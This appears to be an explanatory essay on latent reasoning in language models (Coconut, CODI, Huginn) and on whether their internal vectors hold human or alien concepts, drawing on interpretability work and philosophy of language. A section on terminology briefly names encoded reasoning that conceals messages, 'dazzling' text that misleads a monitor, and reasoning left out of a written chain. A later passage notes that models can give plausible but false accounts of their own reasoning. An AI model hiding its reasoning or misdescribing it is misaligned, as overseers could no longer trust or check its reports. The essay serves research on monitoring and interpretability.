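# Whether latent reasoning in language models uses human concepts or alien abstractions

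## How a language model reasons without writing words

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. To solve a hard problem, a model is usually made to write out intermediate steps before the answer. In latent reasoning, these steps stay inside the network as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the model computes each further step directly from them.

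In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to reason without writing words. They asked it how long a woman called Carmen spent on puzzles over a weekend if she solved 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A schoolchild would work out 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. The model also answered 70, but between the question and the answer it produced six vectors and no written steps. One of those vectors may simply mean "30", or the six may divide the problem up in a way that is not found in arithmetic books and that no phrase describes. To tell which, one has to know where the vectors come from and what training rewarded.

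### From vector to token

The model starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of the input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every position in the text: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) transforms what it finds at its own position. Both add their result to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

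$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Every layer reads from and adds to the same running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers.

At the top of the stack the last position holds a final hidden state, $h_t$. The model turns it into a prediction by a step called unembedding, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write as

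$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by $h_t$ gives that token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model samples a single token, and that token's embedding is the next input.

Choosing a single token discards much of the information in the model's hidden state. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has a hidden state of 5,280 numbers, which take up 84,480 bits at 16 bits each. Its vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most 16 bits. Much of the hidden state is surely redundant, so comparing these sizes overstates the loss, but some information is still lost. For example, if the model gives "30" a probability of 0.6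 and "40" a probability of 0.3, and then samples "30", the token doesn't show that "40" was also likely.

A language model caches some intermediate results at each position, and attention at later positions reads them. But each layer reads only the results cached at the same depth, so what the model computes near the top layers can get back to the bottom layers only through the sampled token.

### Written steps

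In chain of thought, a model writes its reasoning as text before it answers. Once it has written "10 × 3 = 30", the 30 enters at the first layer as input, and the model can use all its layers for the next step. Hao and colleagues measured the benefit with GPT-2 on GSM8k, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The model solved 42.9% of them when trained to write its steps and 16.5% when trained to answer immediately.

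Critics of written reasoning argue that it allocates computation poorly. Most tokens in a chain are there for fluency and a few require real planning, but the model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each. Sampling a token also commits the model to one path, and an early mistake stays in the text.

### Feeding the vector back

A continuous-thought model skips the sampling. In place of a token's embedding, its next input is the previous hidden state, passed through some map $g$:

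$$\text{written step: } \; \mathrm{input}_{t+1} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{latent step: } \; \mathrm{input}_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

The model runs a forward pass on that input, attending to the question and the earlier steps, to produce $h_{t+1}$, and then repeats the process. Each vector it feeds back this way is a latent thought.

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, uses the simplest possible $g$, which feeds the final hidden state back into the model unchanged. The state's size is manageable because it has already gone through the model's last normalisation layer. A special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second one switches it back to text. The number of thoughts between the markers is fixed in advance.

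The harder part is training, because nobody knows what the right latent thoughts are. Coconut starts from problems with written solutions and deletes the writing in stages. For Carmen's puzzles, stage 0 is ordinary training on the question, the three equations and the answer. At stage 1 two latent thoughts take the place of "10 × 3 = 30", and the model has to predict the other two equations and the answer. Stage 2 has four thoughts and one equation. At stage 3 there are six thoughts and only the answer remains. (A further stage keeps the six thoughts and drops whatever text is left in longer solutions.) *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage $k$, for a solution $S$ of $M$ steps to a question $x$, as

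$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(S^{(k+1 \ldots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right],$$

where $h_k$ is the latent state that stands in for the first $k$ steps. Gradients flow back from the remaining text through the chain of thoughts, so each thought changes in whatever direction makes the later text easier to predict.

Researchers disagree over what this training teaches. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes the model as learning to compress the deleted steps. Hao and colleagues say the objective does not encourage this, and they are right about the formula, which does not include the deleted text. Any vector from which later passes can reach 70 would satisfy the loss, whether or not it encodes 30. The written steps still matter a lot in practice. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8k, about twice the score of answering at once but below that of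 written reasoning. When Hao and colleagues trained the same architecture only on questions and answers, without the stages, it scored 14.4%.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, attribute the remaining gap to training in stages, because a model that forgets or half-learns one thought carries the error into every later stage. Their method trains everything at once, using a single network as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the steps and the answer, while the student reads the same question, produces six latent thoughts and then gives the answer. Here $g$ is a two-layer MLP followed by normalisation, and removing it lowers accuracy with GPT-2 only from 43.7% to 42.5%.

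What connects the two roles is a third loss term. Both end with the phrase "The answer is:", and at the colon the teacher's internal vectors already carry the influence of all the written steps. CODI pulls the student's vectors at the colon towards the teacher's, in every one of the $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\,\mathrm{sg}\left[h^{\,l}_{\mathrm{teacher}}\right] - h^{\,l}_{\mathrm{student}}\right|.$$

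The symbol sg (stop gradient) means that this term adjusts only the student. Without the term, GPT-2's accuracy falls to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to remove the last written step from the training data. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the result from that step to the colon, and the vectors there would contain little reasoning for the student to match.

CODI matches a written chain of reasoning at only one token, the colon, though it is sometimes described as matching the chain step by step. None of its six latent thoughts has a target of its own, so the computation can be split among them in any way that produces the right state at the colon. This makes it much harder to say what each thought should mean than if every step were matched. With GPT-2, CODI comes close to written reasoning (43.7% against 44.1%). With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, it is a few points behind (55.6% against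 61.6%) but takes 0.27 seconds per problem instead of 0.73.

All of these are small models on narrow tasks. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut and CODI on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but at four billion parameters that model is still far smaller than frontier models. The arithmetic training set is also narrow. It has 385,000 worked problems, most of them generated by prompting GPT-4, and the main experiments use solutions written only as equations, with the English removed. So the reasoning that Coconut and CODI learned from these problems used human concepts and a very plain vocabulary.

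### Looping the layers

Huginn changes a different part of the machine. It is a looped model, meaning that it runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. Geiping and colleagues divide it into three blocks: a prelude $P$ of two layers that takes in the text, a core $R$ of four layers that repeats, and a coda $C$ of two layers that produces the token probabilities $p$. For an input $x$ and $r$ loops,

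$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

The state starts as random noise, and the core refines it in a loop, taking the embedded text $e$ as input each time. With 32 loops, the eight physical layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 effective layers. The latent thoughts here are the successive states $s_i$, all computed for a single token. The model ordinarily starts from new noise for the next token. It can also start from the previous token's last state, and the new state then settles in one or two fewer loops.

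Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn from scratch to predict the next token, using about 800 billion tokens of public text weighted towards code and mathematics. They needed no worked solutions to delete or imitate. During training they chose the number of loops at random, around a mean of 32. Because the loop could stop at many different points, many of the intermediate states presumably have to be readable by the coda. But no human sentence corresponds to any particular loop in the way that a deleted equation corresponds to a pair of Coconut's thoughts.

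Looping improves Huginn's accuracy. On GSM8k, with written steps allowed, it scores zero with one loop and 34.8% with 32 under the stricter way of marking. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that when the written steps are suppressed, the model scores well below what it reaches with them, even with extra loops. Looping also takes more time and memory. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every loop adds its full running time, and a standard cache stores a separate set of entries for each layer on each loop. Geiping and colleagues were able to shrink Huginn's cache by overwriting entries from earlier loops, with no drop on a conversation benchmark.

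### Reading a vector

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything taken singly. Researchers who study the insides of networks therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the vector space, or sometimes a more complicated shape, that stands for some property, such as "this number is a duration" or "this text is French". On the simplest picture a hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ has length one and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Projecting $h$ onto one direction reads off that feature, with some interference from the others:

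$$h \cdot f_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

Directions at right angles to one another would not interfere, but a space of 768 dimensions (the width of GPT-2 Small) has room for only 768 of them. A network can store more properties than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called feature superposition. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If one feature is active at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that ignores negative values recovers the right answer. If two are active, both still register, at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and nothing registers. Overlap therefore does little harm as long as few features are active together. The directions stored this way need not have names in English. (Superposition is also the name for a separate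 claim, that a single latent thought holds several candidate next steps at once.)

The quickest way to read a latent thought is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector, as if the model were about to write a token, and shows which tokens score highest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe print the results for Carmen's puzzles, and they look very much like the schoolchild's working. The top tokens for the first thought are the marker that introduces an answer, then 3 and 10. The second thought has 30 at the top. The third is mostly junk, with "whereas" in third place, though the "plus" in tenth may be meaningful. The fourth has the answer marker again, then 5 and 8. The fifth has 40 at the top, and the state that the model computes from the sixth has 70.

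The top tokens on such a list may not show what the vector holds. Any vector produces a top ten, and part of a vector can spread its effect so thinly over the vocabulary that no token near the top reflects it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined four latent-reasoning models on arithmetic. In three of them, the ten highest tokens hold at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. In the fourth, CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, it takes 5,000 tokens to reach 90%. A 30 at the top of the list also doesn't establish that later steps use it. That requires a causal test, which changes the vector and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

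### Two things that go by similar names

An ordinary language model can still do several steps of reasoning in its layers between one token and the next. Hagendorff (2025) calls these "reasoning leaps", such as the jump from the end of a sum to its result. Some writers group them with Coconut. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts any reasoning that produces no intermediate text as implicit, and Hao and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used "latent reasoning" for computation inside an ordinary transformer. Reasoning leaps and Coconut differ in how long the reasoning can continue. One forward pass of GPT-2 Small allows at most twelve layers' worth of steps before the model must produce a token, whereas a model that feeds its vectors back can in principle go on indefinitely.

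*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a taxonomy because researchers kept misunderstanding each other on this point. It uses "neuralese" only for reasoning of arbitrary depth in a network's vectors, made possible by recurrence, as in Coconut, CODI and Huginn. "Hidden parallelized reasoning" refers to important steps that a model computes in parallel in its layers and leaves out of its written chain of thought. "Encoded reasoning" refers to text with a concealed message, and "dazzling" to text that misleads whoever is monitoring it.

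The category most often mistaken for neuralese is "linguistic drift", in which a model's written reasoning turns into clipped ungrammatical notes, a mixture of languages or invented jargon. The post's request that people stop calling this neuralese is sensible, because the reasoning still consists of tokens, even if it can be baffling. Anyone can count how often a strange word recurs, compare the contexts in which it appears, or replace it with another word and run the model again. Latent thoughts are vectors, and two of them are almost never identical, so someone has to decide which differences matter before making such comparisons.

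## What counts as a human concept, a wordless one and an alien one

People call a model's internal concepts alien for very different reasons. Some mean only that no word fits the concept, while others mean that no human being could ever understand it. It helps to sort concepts into four grades, by what a person would need in order to grasp them:

- A named concept has a word or a set phrase. "Crossword", "minute" and "30" are examples.
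- A describable concept has no word, but a short description in language or mathematics picks it out.
- A teachable concept has no short description that would let someone apply it, though people can learn it from examples or practice. Most people recognise a friend's handwriting this way.
- An alien concept is out of reach by all of these routes, however long people study it.

Only a concept of the last grade is an alien abstraction, though many writers use "alien" more loosely. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes "alien concepts" that models derive from data and proposes coining new words for them. A new word could help people understand a concept only if they are able to grasp it, though it might help them control a model even if they are not.

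A missing word is weak evidence that a concept is alien, because many familiar concepts lack a word of their own. *Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022), a dissertation on whether human languages can all express the same meanings, gives the example of *schadenfreude*. English needs four words for it ("pleasure at another's misfortune"), but English speakers understand the emotion. A model's vocabulary also lacks tokens for some ordinary ideas. A latent thought representing "the minutes left once the crosswords are done" would match no token very well, even though the idea is mundane.

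A reasoning step isn't alien just because its only description runs to a thousand pages. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, draws a similar distinction for facts. His example is the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so no one will ever finish stating that fact, but each part of it is easy to state. Hofweber calls such facts de facto ineffable and reserves "completely ineffable" for what people couldn't think or say even with unlimited time and memory. A step with a thousand-page description may be just as useless as an alien one to someone trying to monitor a model, but more time or better tools would help.

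Reading out the numbers that make up a latent thought, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small, puts the thought into words but doesn't make it describable. Hofweber points out that a camera can represent a scene without anyone having the concepts to say what is going on in it. A list of numbers can likewise represent a thought that no one has the concepts to describe.

### Units, combination and procedure

A latent computation can be strange in its units (features such as "30" or "duration"), in how it combines them, or in what it does with the result.

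Unfamiliar procedures can run on perfectly familiar units. To find how long Carmen's sudokus take, a schoolchild multiplies 8 by 5. A network could instead compute

$$\frac{(8+5)^2 - (8-5)^2}{4} = \frac{169 - 9}{4} = 40.$$

Someone reading the intermediate states would find the ordinary numbers 13, 3, 169 and 9, and might not realize they were part of a multiplication. The procedure can still be described, and people once multiplied this way using printed tables of quarter squares. Some small networks use an even stranger procedure, adding numbers by rotation. Conversely, a majority vote is a familiar procedure even if nobody can describe the features being counted.

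How concepts are combined is easier to overlook. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of the directions for "3", "10", "crossword" and "minute". A sum is the same in any order, so this one could mean 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each or 10 crosswords at 3 minutes each. An English sentence would have to specify which. A network can make the distinction with extra features, such as "3, as a count of puzzles", but this problem doesn't require them because the product is 30 either way.

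When vocabulary projection of the latent thoughts yields a 30 and a 40, that gives some evidence about the units of the model's reasoning, but much less about how the model combines them or what procedure it runs.

### Three hard cases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" in the 1950s as a puzzle about prediction. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

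Grue is a very strange concept, but it is describable, since its definition takes one sentence. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". The length of a description therefore depends partly on the vocabulary one starts with, which blurs the border between describable and teachable concepts. In a network, the main problem with a feature like grue would be that researchers could mislabel it. They label a feature by looking at inputs on which it is active. If it behaves like "green" on all of those and differently elsewhere, they will wrongly call it "green".

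Next, take a direction that mixes two labelled properties. Let $f_1$ stand for "French" and $f_2$ for "duration", at right angles to each other, and let

$$m = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If each feature is either off or on at strength 1, the reading along $m$ is 0 when neither is on, about 0.71 when one is, and about 1.41 when both are. What $m$ stands for depends on how later layers use it. If they respond only to readings above 1, it stands for "French text about a duration". If they respond to anything above 0.5, it stands for "French, or about a duration, or both", which is an odd category but easy to describe. If no later layer reads along $m$, it is just a direction someone chose and doesn't stand for a concept that could be classified.

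The last case is a feature for a rare pattern in source code. Suppose it is active only in test files, on the closing bracket of a function call whose result the program never uses. Most people could not make sense of it. An experienced programmer could describe it in a sentence or, if the pattern were messier, might learn to spot it from a few hundred examples. The grades therefore have to be based on what the best-placed people could understand, given time to learn.

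Edward, in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, distinguishes what a person can conceive of now from what that person could come to conceive of. Someone who has never seen or heard of a fox may be unable to conceive of one, but can learn to. On Edward's reading of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a person who first had to acquire a greatly superior mind would no longer count as one of "us". An alien concept is one that people could acquire only by gaining such a mind.

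### Could anything be alien?

Perhaps nothing could meet a standard this high. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme wholly unlike ours makes no sense. He treats conceptual schemes as languages, and says two languages share a scheme if people can translate one into the other. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours. To recognise it as a language, we would need a test other than translation, and the most promising candidate is whether it fits experience. But on Davidson's account, a theory that fits all possible experience is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but not translatable, and he denies that we understand truth apart from translation. For example, to state when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, we say that it is true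 when snow is white, which already translates the sentence.

Davidson treats partial failures of translation differently. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted boats), he may have misjudged the boat or he may use the word differently. His listener can weigh these options only because the two of them agree about nearly everything else. Local breakdowns in translation make sense against that shared background. Davidson concludes that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes this conclusion. It uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples and claims that his step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" relies on an equivocation.

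Davidson's method of interpretation starts from sentences that speakers hold true, and a latent thought is not such a sentence, so his argument can't rule out an untranslatable vector. But it does make it hard to show that a vector is untranslatable. Anyone who claims to have found one needs evidence that the vector represents something, beyond playing some part in the computation, and the most natural evidence is that its effects match a content that people can state. The argument also leaves room for a few untranslatable features among many familiar ones, which is more plausible for a model trained on human text than that all of them are untranslatable.

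Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, defended a more optimistic view in the 1970s. His effability principle says that every thought can be expressed by some sentence in every natural language. This is disputed even for human languages. The blog post *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* argues that a single counterexample would refute the principle and that nobody has yet produced one. Enos surveys the proposed counterexamples, including claims that Pirahã has no word for "all" and that Nez Perce has no way to express "must". Enos thinks the consequences for Katz's exact formulation are severe, but also that the question is badly posed, because nobody can say precisely where one language ends and another begins.

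If Katz is right, any latent thought that expresses a proposition has the same content as some English sentence, though perhaps a very long one. But a single feature is at most part of a thought, and much of what happens in a network may not express a proposition at all. Katz's principle is also stronger than a sceptic about alien concepts needs. Enos distinguishes what the sentences of a language can express from what speakers can communicate by pointing, drawing or miming, and teaching by example belongs in the second category. A concept that people could learn only from examples, and that no sentence could express, would count against Katz's principle but still be a human concept.

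Nagel (1974) takes the other side in *What is it like to be a bat?*. He distinguishes facts for which humans happen to lack the concepts from facts for which they could never have the concepts, because of how human minds are structured. His example of the first kind is transfinite numbers, which would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. His example of the second is a bat's experience. People can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, but they still don't know what it is like for the bat.

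Nagel's bat is a poor analogy for a latent thought. Nagel says that human scientists can learn about bat neurophysiology without the obstacle they face in knowing what it is like to be a bat, and that a Martian without vision could understand lightning as a physical phenomenon. What a vector does inside a network is comparable to the bat's neurophysiology. The analogy would apply only if the model had experiences and a translation of its latent thoughts left them out.

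An argument in Nagel's later book, *The View from Nowhere* (1986), carries over better. As Edward (2009) recounts it in *Nagel on Conceivability*, people whose mental age stays at nine can't conceive of some things that other adults can, so there might be beings who can conceive of things we can't. Edward finds this unconvincing. Even if the argument works, it shows only that minds well above ours could have alien concepts. GPT-2 Small struggles with grade-school word problems, so the argument doesn't apply to it, and its latent thoughts can't settle what a far more capable model might do.

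In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Matti Eklund (2024) calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression, or additional ways of combining them, that make a difference to meaning. Predicate logic is alien in this sense relative to propositional logic, which treats whole statements as its smallest units and so can't break "every crossword is a puzzle" into parts. A language is alien outright if it is alien relative to every familiar one. Eklund thinks it plausible that such languages are possible, and in his book *Alien Structure* (2024) he asks whether reality itself might have a structure that only they could properly present. New concepts alone don't make a language alien in this sense, and Mahant (2025), in a review of the book, also titled *Alien Structure*, calls the existence of languages with mutually untranslatable words an "easy question" compared with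 the one Eklund asks.

One of Eklund's test cases is a "flat" language, proposed by the philosopher Peter Sullivan, in which all expressions are of one type and a sentence is a string of them, such as "αβγ". A hidden state has much the same form if it is a sum of feature directions. "Mortal senile wise" seems to lack all grammar, but it could just mean that something is mortal, senile and wise, which is ordinary predication. Eklund calls this the disguise objection. Likewise, a vector in which "duration" and "30" are active may just mean that something is a duration and is 30.

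Eklund doesn't accept the objection as a refutation, but he grants that it makes alienness hard to establish by example. If he explains "αβγ" in English, the critic says that it was English all along. If he declines to, the critic doubts that it means anything. Anyone who presents a latent thought as alien will face the same dilemma. (Filcheva, in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, goes further than the critic and argues that truths with a structure humans can't in principle represent are incoherent.)

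Mahant raises the worry that if very different-looking sentences can have familiar contents, familiar-looking sentences might have alien ones. Mahant notes that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed something like this for the outputs of AI systems. By the same reasoning, a latent thought that projects to "30" may be structured in a way that English can't reproduce.

### Supplying a missing word

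If a concept lacks only a word, it should be possible to add one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They froze the network, added one new token and trained only its embedding. Each training question ended with a request of the form "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. The answers all shared a property, such as being one sentence long or being wrong, but no example described that property.

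Next, they asked the model for synonyms of the new word and then gave it a twelve-part questionnaire about the word's meaning. A second model condensed the questionnaire answers into one long description. To check the synonym and the description, Hewitt and colleagues put each into the prompt in place of the new word. The percentages below show how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers each replacement closed on test questions. A figure above 100 means that the model overshot the training answers.

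| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions do nearly as well as the trained word on average, and far better than any single synonym. We would expect this if the new embeddings mostly encode describable concepts.

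The exception was answers that use "like" unusually often, for which the description closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" more often in its replies to the questionnaire instead of reporting that it did so, and that the second model's summary picked this up. A person can state this property in half a dozen words, so a concept may be very simple even when the model that uses it fails to describe it.

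In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to a separate and larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. The label is strange, but the concept behind it, brevity, is a human one. Vocabulary projection can mislead in the same way, because a puzzling token at the top of the list may stand for something ordinary.

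All seven properties had short English descriptions before the experiment, since Hewitt and colleagues produced the training answers by asking a strong model for them in English. A harder test required answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. People can state this definition exactly and still be unable to sort answers by it without running Gemini.

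A latent thought in Coconut enters the network at the same point as a trained word, so one could ask the model the same questions about it. But Hewitt and colleagues fitted each of the seven words to 2,100 training examples, all of which used the word in the same kind of request. A latent thought arises while the model works on a single problem, and Coconut's training doesn't require it to work in a sentence. Hewitt also acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned from a new word.

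## Three standards for saying that reasoning is expressible in language

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a text captures a vector by replacing a trained word with a description. Other tests are stricter or looser. An auditor may want proof that the text leaves out nothing important, while someone who only needs the answer to a sum doesn't need to know what the vector held. People who disagree about whether latent reasoning "can be put into words" may have different tests in mind, so this section defines three: faithful paraphrase, lossy summary and behavioural equivalence.

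### Definitions

Let $z$ be a latent thought, $t$ a text that a person or a program has made from it, and $r$ a fixed procedure that turns the text back into a vector, $r(t)$. Let $F_a(z)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to everything it might write after $z$ when experimenters make a change $a$ elsewhere, such as using a different number in the question or a different latent thought later in the chain.

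The text is a faithful paraphrase of $z$ if

$$F_a(r(t)) = F_a(z) \quad \text{for every } a \in A,$$

where $A$ is a list of changes, fixed in advance, that includes making no change at all. Real networks will almost never match exactly, so in practice the experimenters also have to set a tolerance. The procedure $r$ may see only the text. If it could see the question too, it could run the model again and recompute $z$, and a blank page would pass as a paraphrase.

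A lossy summary has to be true of $z$ and keep a stated share of its information, but it may leave things out. The information that matters here is what later computation uses. If two vectors give the same $F_a$ for every change in $A$, the rest of the model can't tell them apart, so let $u(z)$ be the group of vectors that are interchangeable with $z$ in this way. Over a given collection of problems, the share that the texts keep is

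$$\frac{I(t;u)}{H(u)},$$

where $H(u)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the group, and $I(t;u)$ is how many of those bits a reader learns from the text.

Whether a text is true of $z$ depends on the network, and a text can sound sensible without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reasoned. They argue that human judges can't measure faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. Nor does it help to check whether an explanation is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.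 (A model can also give a plausible and false account of itself, as when it adds two numbers by an unusual method and then describes the one taught in school.)

Behavioural equivalence holds on a set of problems $X$ if some way of reasoning in text gives the same answer as the latent model to every problem in $X$. The definition doesn't involve $z$. Similar accuracy isn't enough to establish equivalence. On GSM8k, CODI and written reasoning score nearly the same with GPT-2, but each solves fewer than half of the problems, so they could in principle solve none of the same ones. That is unlikely, but only a problem-by-problem comparison can rule it out.

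### A toy case

Suppose a smudge on the page leaves it unclear whether Carmen solved 3 crosswords or 4, so that they took her either 30 or 40 minutes. A latent thought leans towards 30:

$$z = 0.6\, f_{30} + 0.4\, f_{40} + 0.3\, g.$$

The three directions have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and $g$ is a feature that no word names. Later layers score the two candidates as

$$S_{30} = z \cdot f_{30}, \qquad S_{40} = z \cdot f_{40} + c\,(z \cdot g),$$

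where $c$ depends on the rest of the question and is 0 in most problems and 1 in a few. When $c$ is 0 the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model settles on 30 minutes, adds 40 for the sudokus and answers 70. When $c$ is 1, the score for 40 minutes rises to 0.7, and the model answers 80.

Suppose that across many problems, the weight on 30 takes one of 16 equally likely values (0, 1/15, 2/15, ..., 1), and the remaining weight is on 40. The strength of $g$ independently takes one of four equally likely values. Later layers then use 4 + 2 = 6 bits of information from each latent thought. The table shows what happens when $r$ rebuilds the vector from three different texts.

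| Text | True of $z$? | Bits kept | Answer if $c=0$ | Answer if $c=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The crosswords took 30 minutes." | No | 1 of 6 | 70 | 70 |
| "60% on 30 minutes, 40% on 40 minutes." | Yes | 4 of 6 | 70 | 70 |
| The same, plus "and 0.3 of $g$" | Yes | 6 of 6 | 70 | 80 |
| (the latent thought itself) | | 6 of 6 | 70 | 80 |

Text that always states the likelier value, like the text about 30 minutes, is behaviourally equivalent to the latent model on any set of problems where $c$ is 0. But it misdescribes $z$, in which 30 is only the likelier value. The text with the percentages is a lossy summary that keeps two thirds of the information. Nobody would notice the missing third until a question set $c$ to 1, which is why a paraphrase has to hold when the inputs are altered.

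The text that mentions $g$ passes as a faithful paraphrase if $r$ has the direction $g$ stored, but a person reading it may learn nothing from it. If researchers can work out what $g$ does and which questions set $c$ to 1, they can replace the label with a description, and the lack of a word for $g$ doesn't matter. If they can't, only a program can use the label, and the text is still a lossy summary for a human reader.

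Even the text with the percentages is true only because of how the later layers use the two weights. If those layers instead multiplied each value by its weight and added the results, the same vector would stand for 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34 minutes, and a text about two rival candidates would be false.

### What follows from what

A faithful paraphrase keeps all the information that later computation uses. The rebuilt vector is interchangeable with $z$, so the text determines which group $z$ belongs to. But the text's ordinary meaning may still be false. Two networks could use "lovely weather today" as a code for some vector, and $r$ would rebuild that vector perfectly. A paraphrase is therefore also a true description only if what people understand from the text matches the information $r$ recovers from it. The same mismatch could arise in natural language autoencoders, in which one model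 describes a vector and another rebuilds it from the description.

If every latent thought in a chain has a faithful paraphrase, behavioural equivalence follows too. The model could compute a thought, write the text, throw the vector away and continue from $r(t)$, and it would reach the same answers with its reasoning passing through text at every step. (If the paraphrases are only approximate, small errors could build up over six thoughts and change an answer.)

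A description can be a lossy summary without being a paraphrase or producing equivalent behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite a hidden state as a short list of features that researchers then label. Bushnaq writes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts, that replacing the original state with one rebuilt from these features usually makes a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This estimate is extrapolated from scaling curves and applies to the tools available when Bushnaq wrote. Researchers can still learn a lot about a state from a list of features, even if the list is a bad substitute for it.

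Behavioural equivalence entails nothing about $z$. A network that multiplies 8 by 5 using quarter squares gives the same answers as a pupil who knows the times tables, but the pupil's working does not describe how the network calculates them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, the three standards would differ much less.

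*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general way to draw these distinctions. It treats both a network and an explanation of it as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The explanation is good if changing one of its variables has the same effect as the matching change inside the network. A "bijective translation" keeps every detail of the network, which is slightly more than a faithful paraphrase needs, since a paraphrase may drop whatever later computation ignores. A "constructive abstraction" merges details into coarser variables, much as assembly code describes what a computer does without mentioning individual bits. It loses information, but everything it implies about changes to its own variables must be correct. In the limiting case, the model describes only behaviour and has two variables, an input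 and the output it causes.

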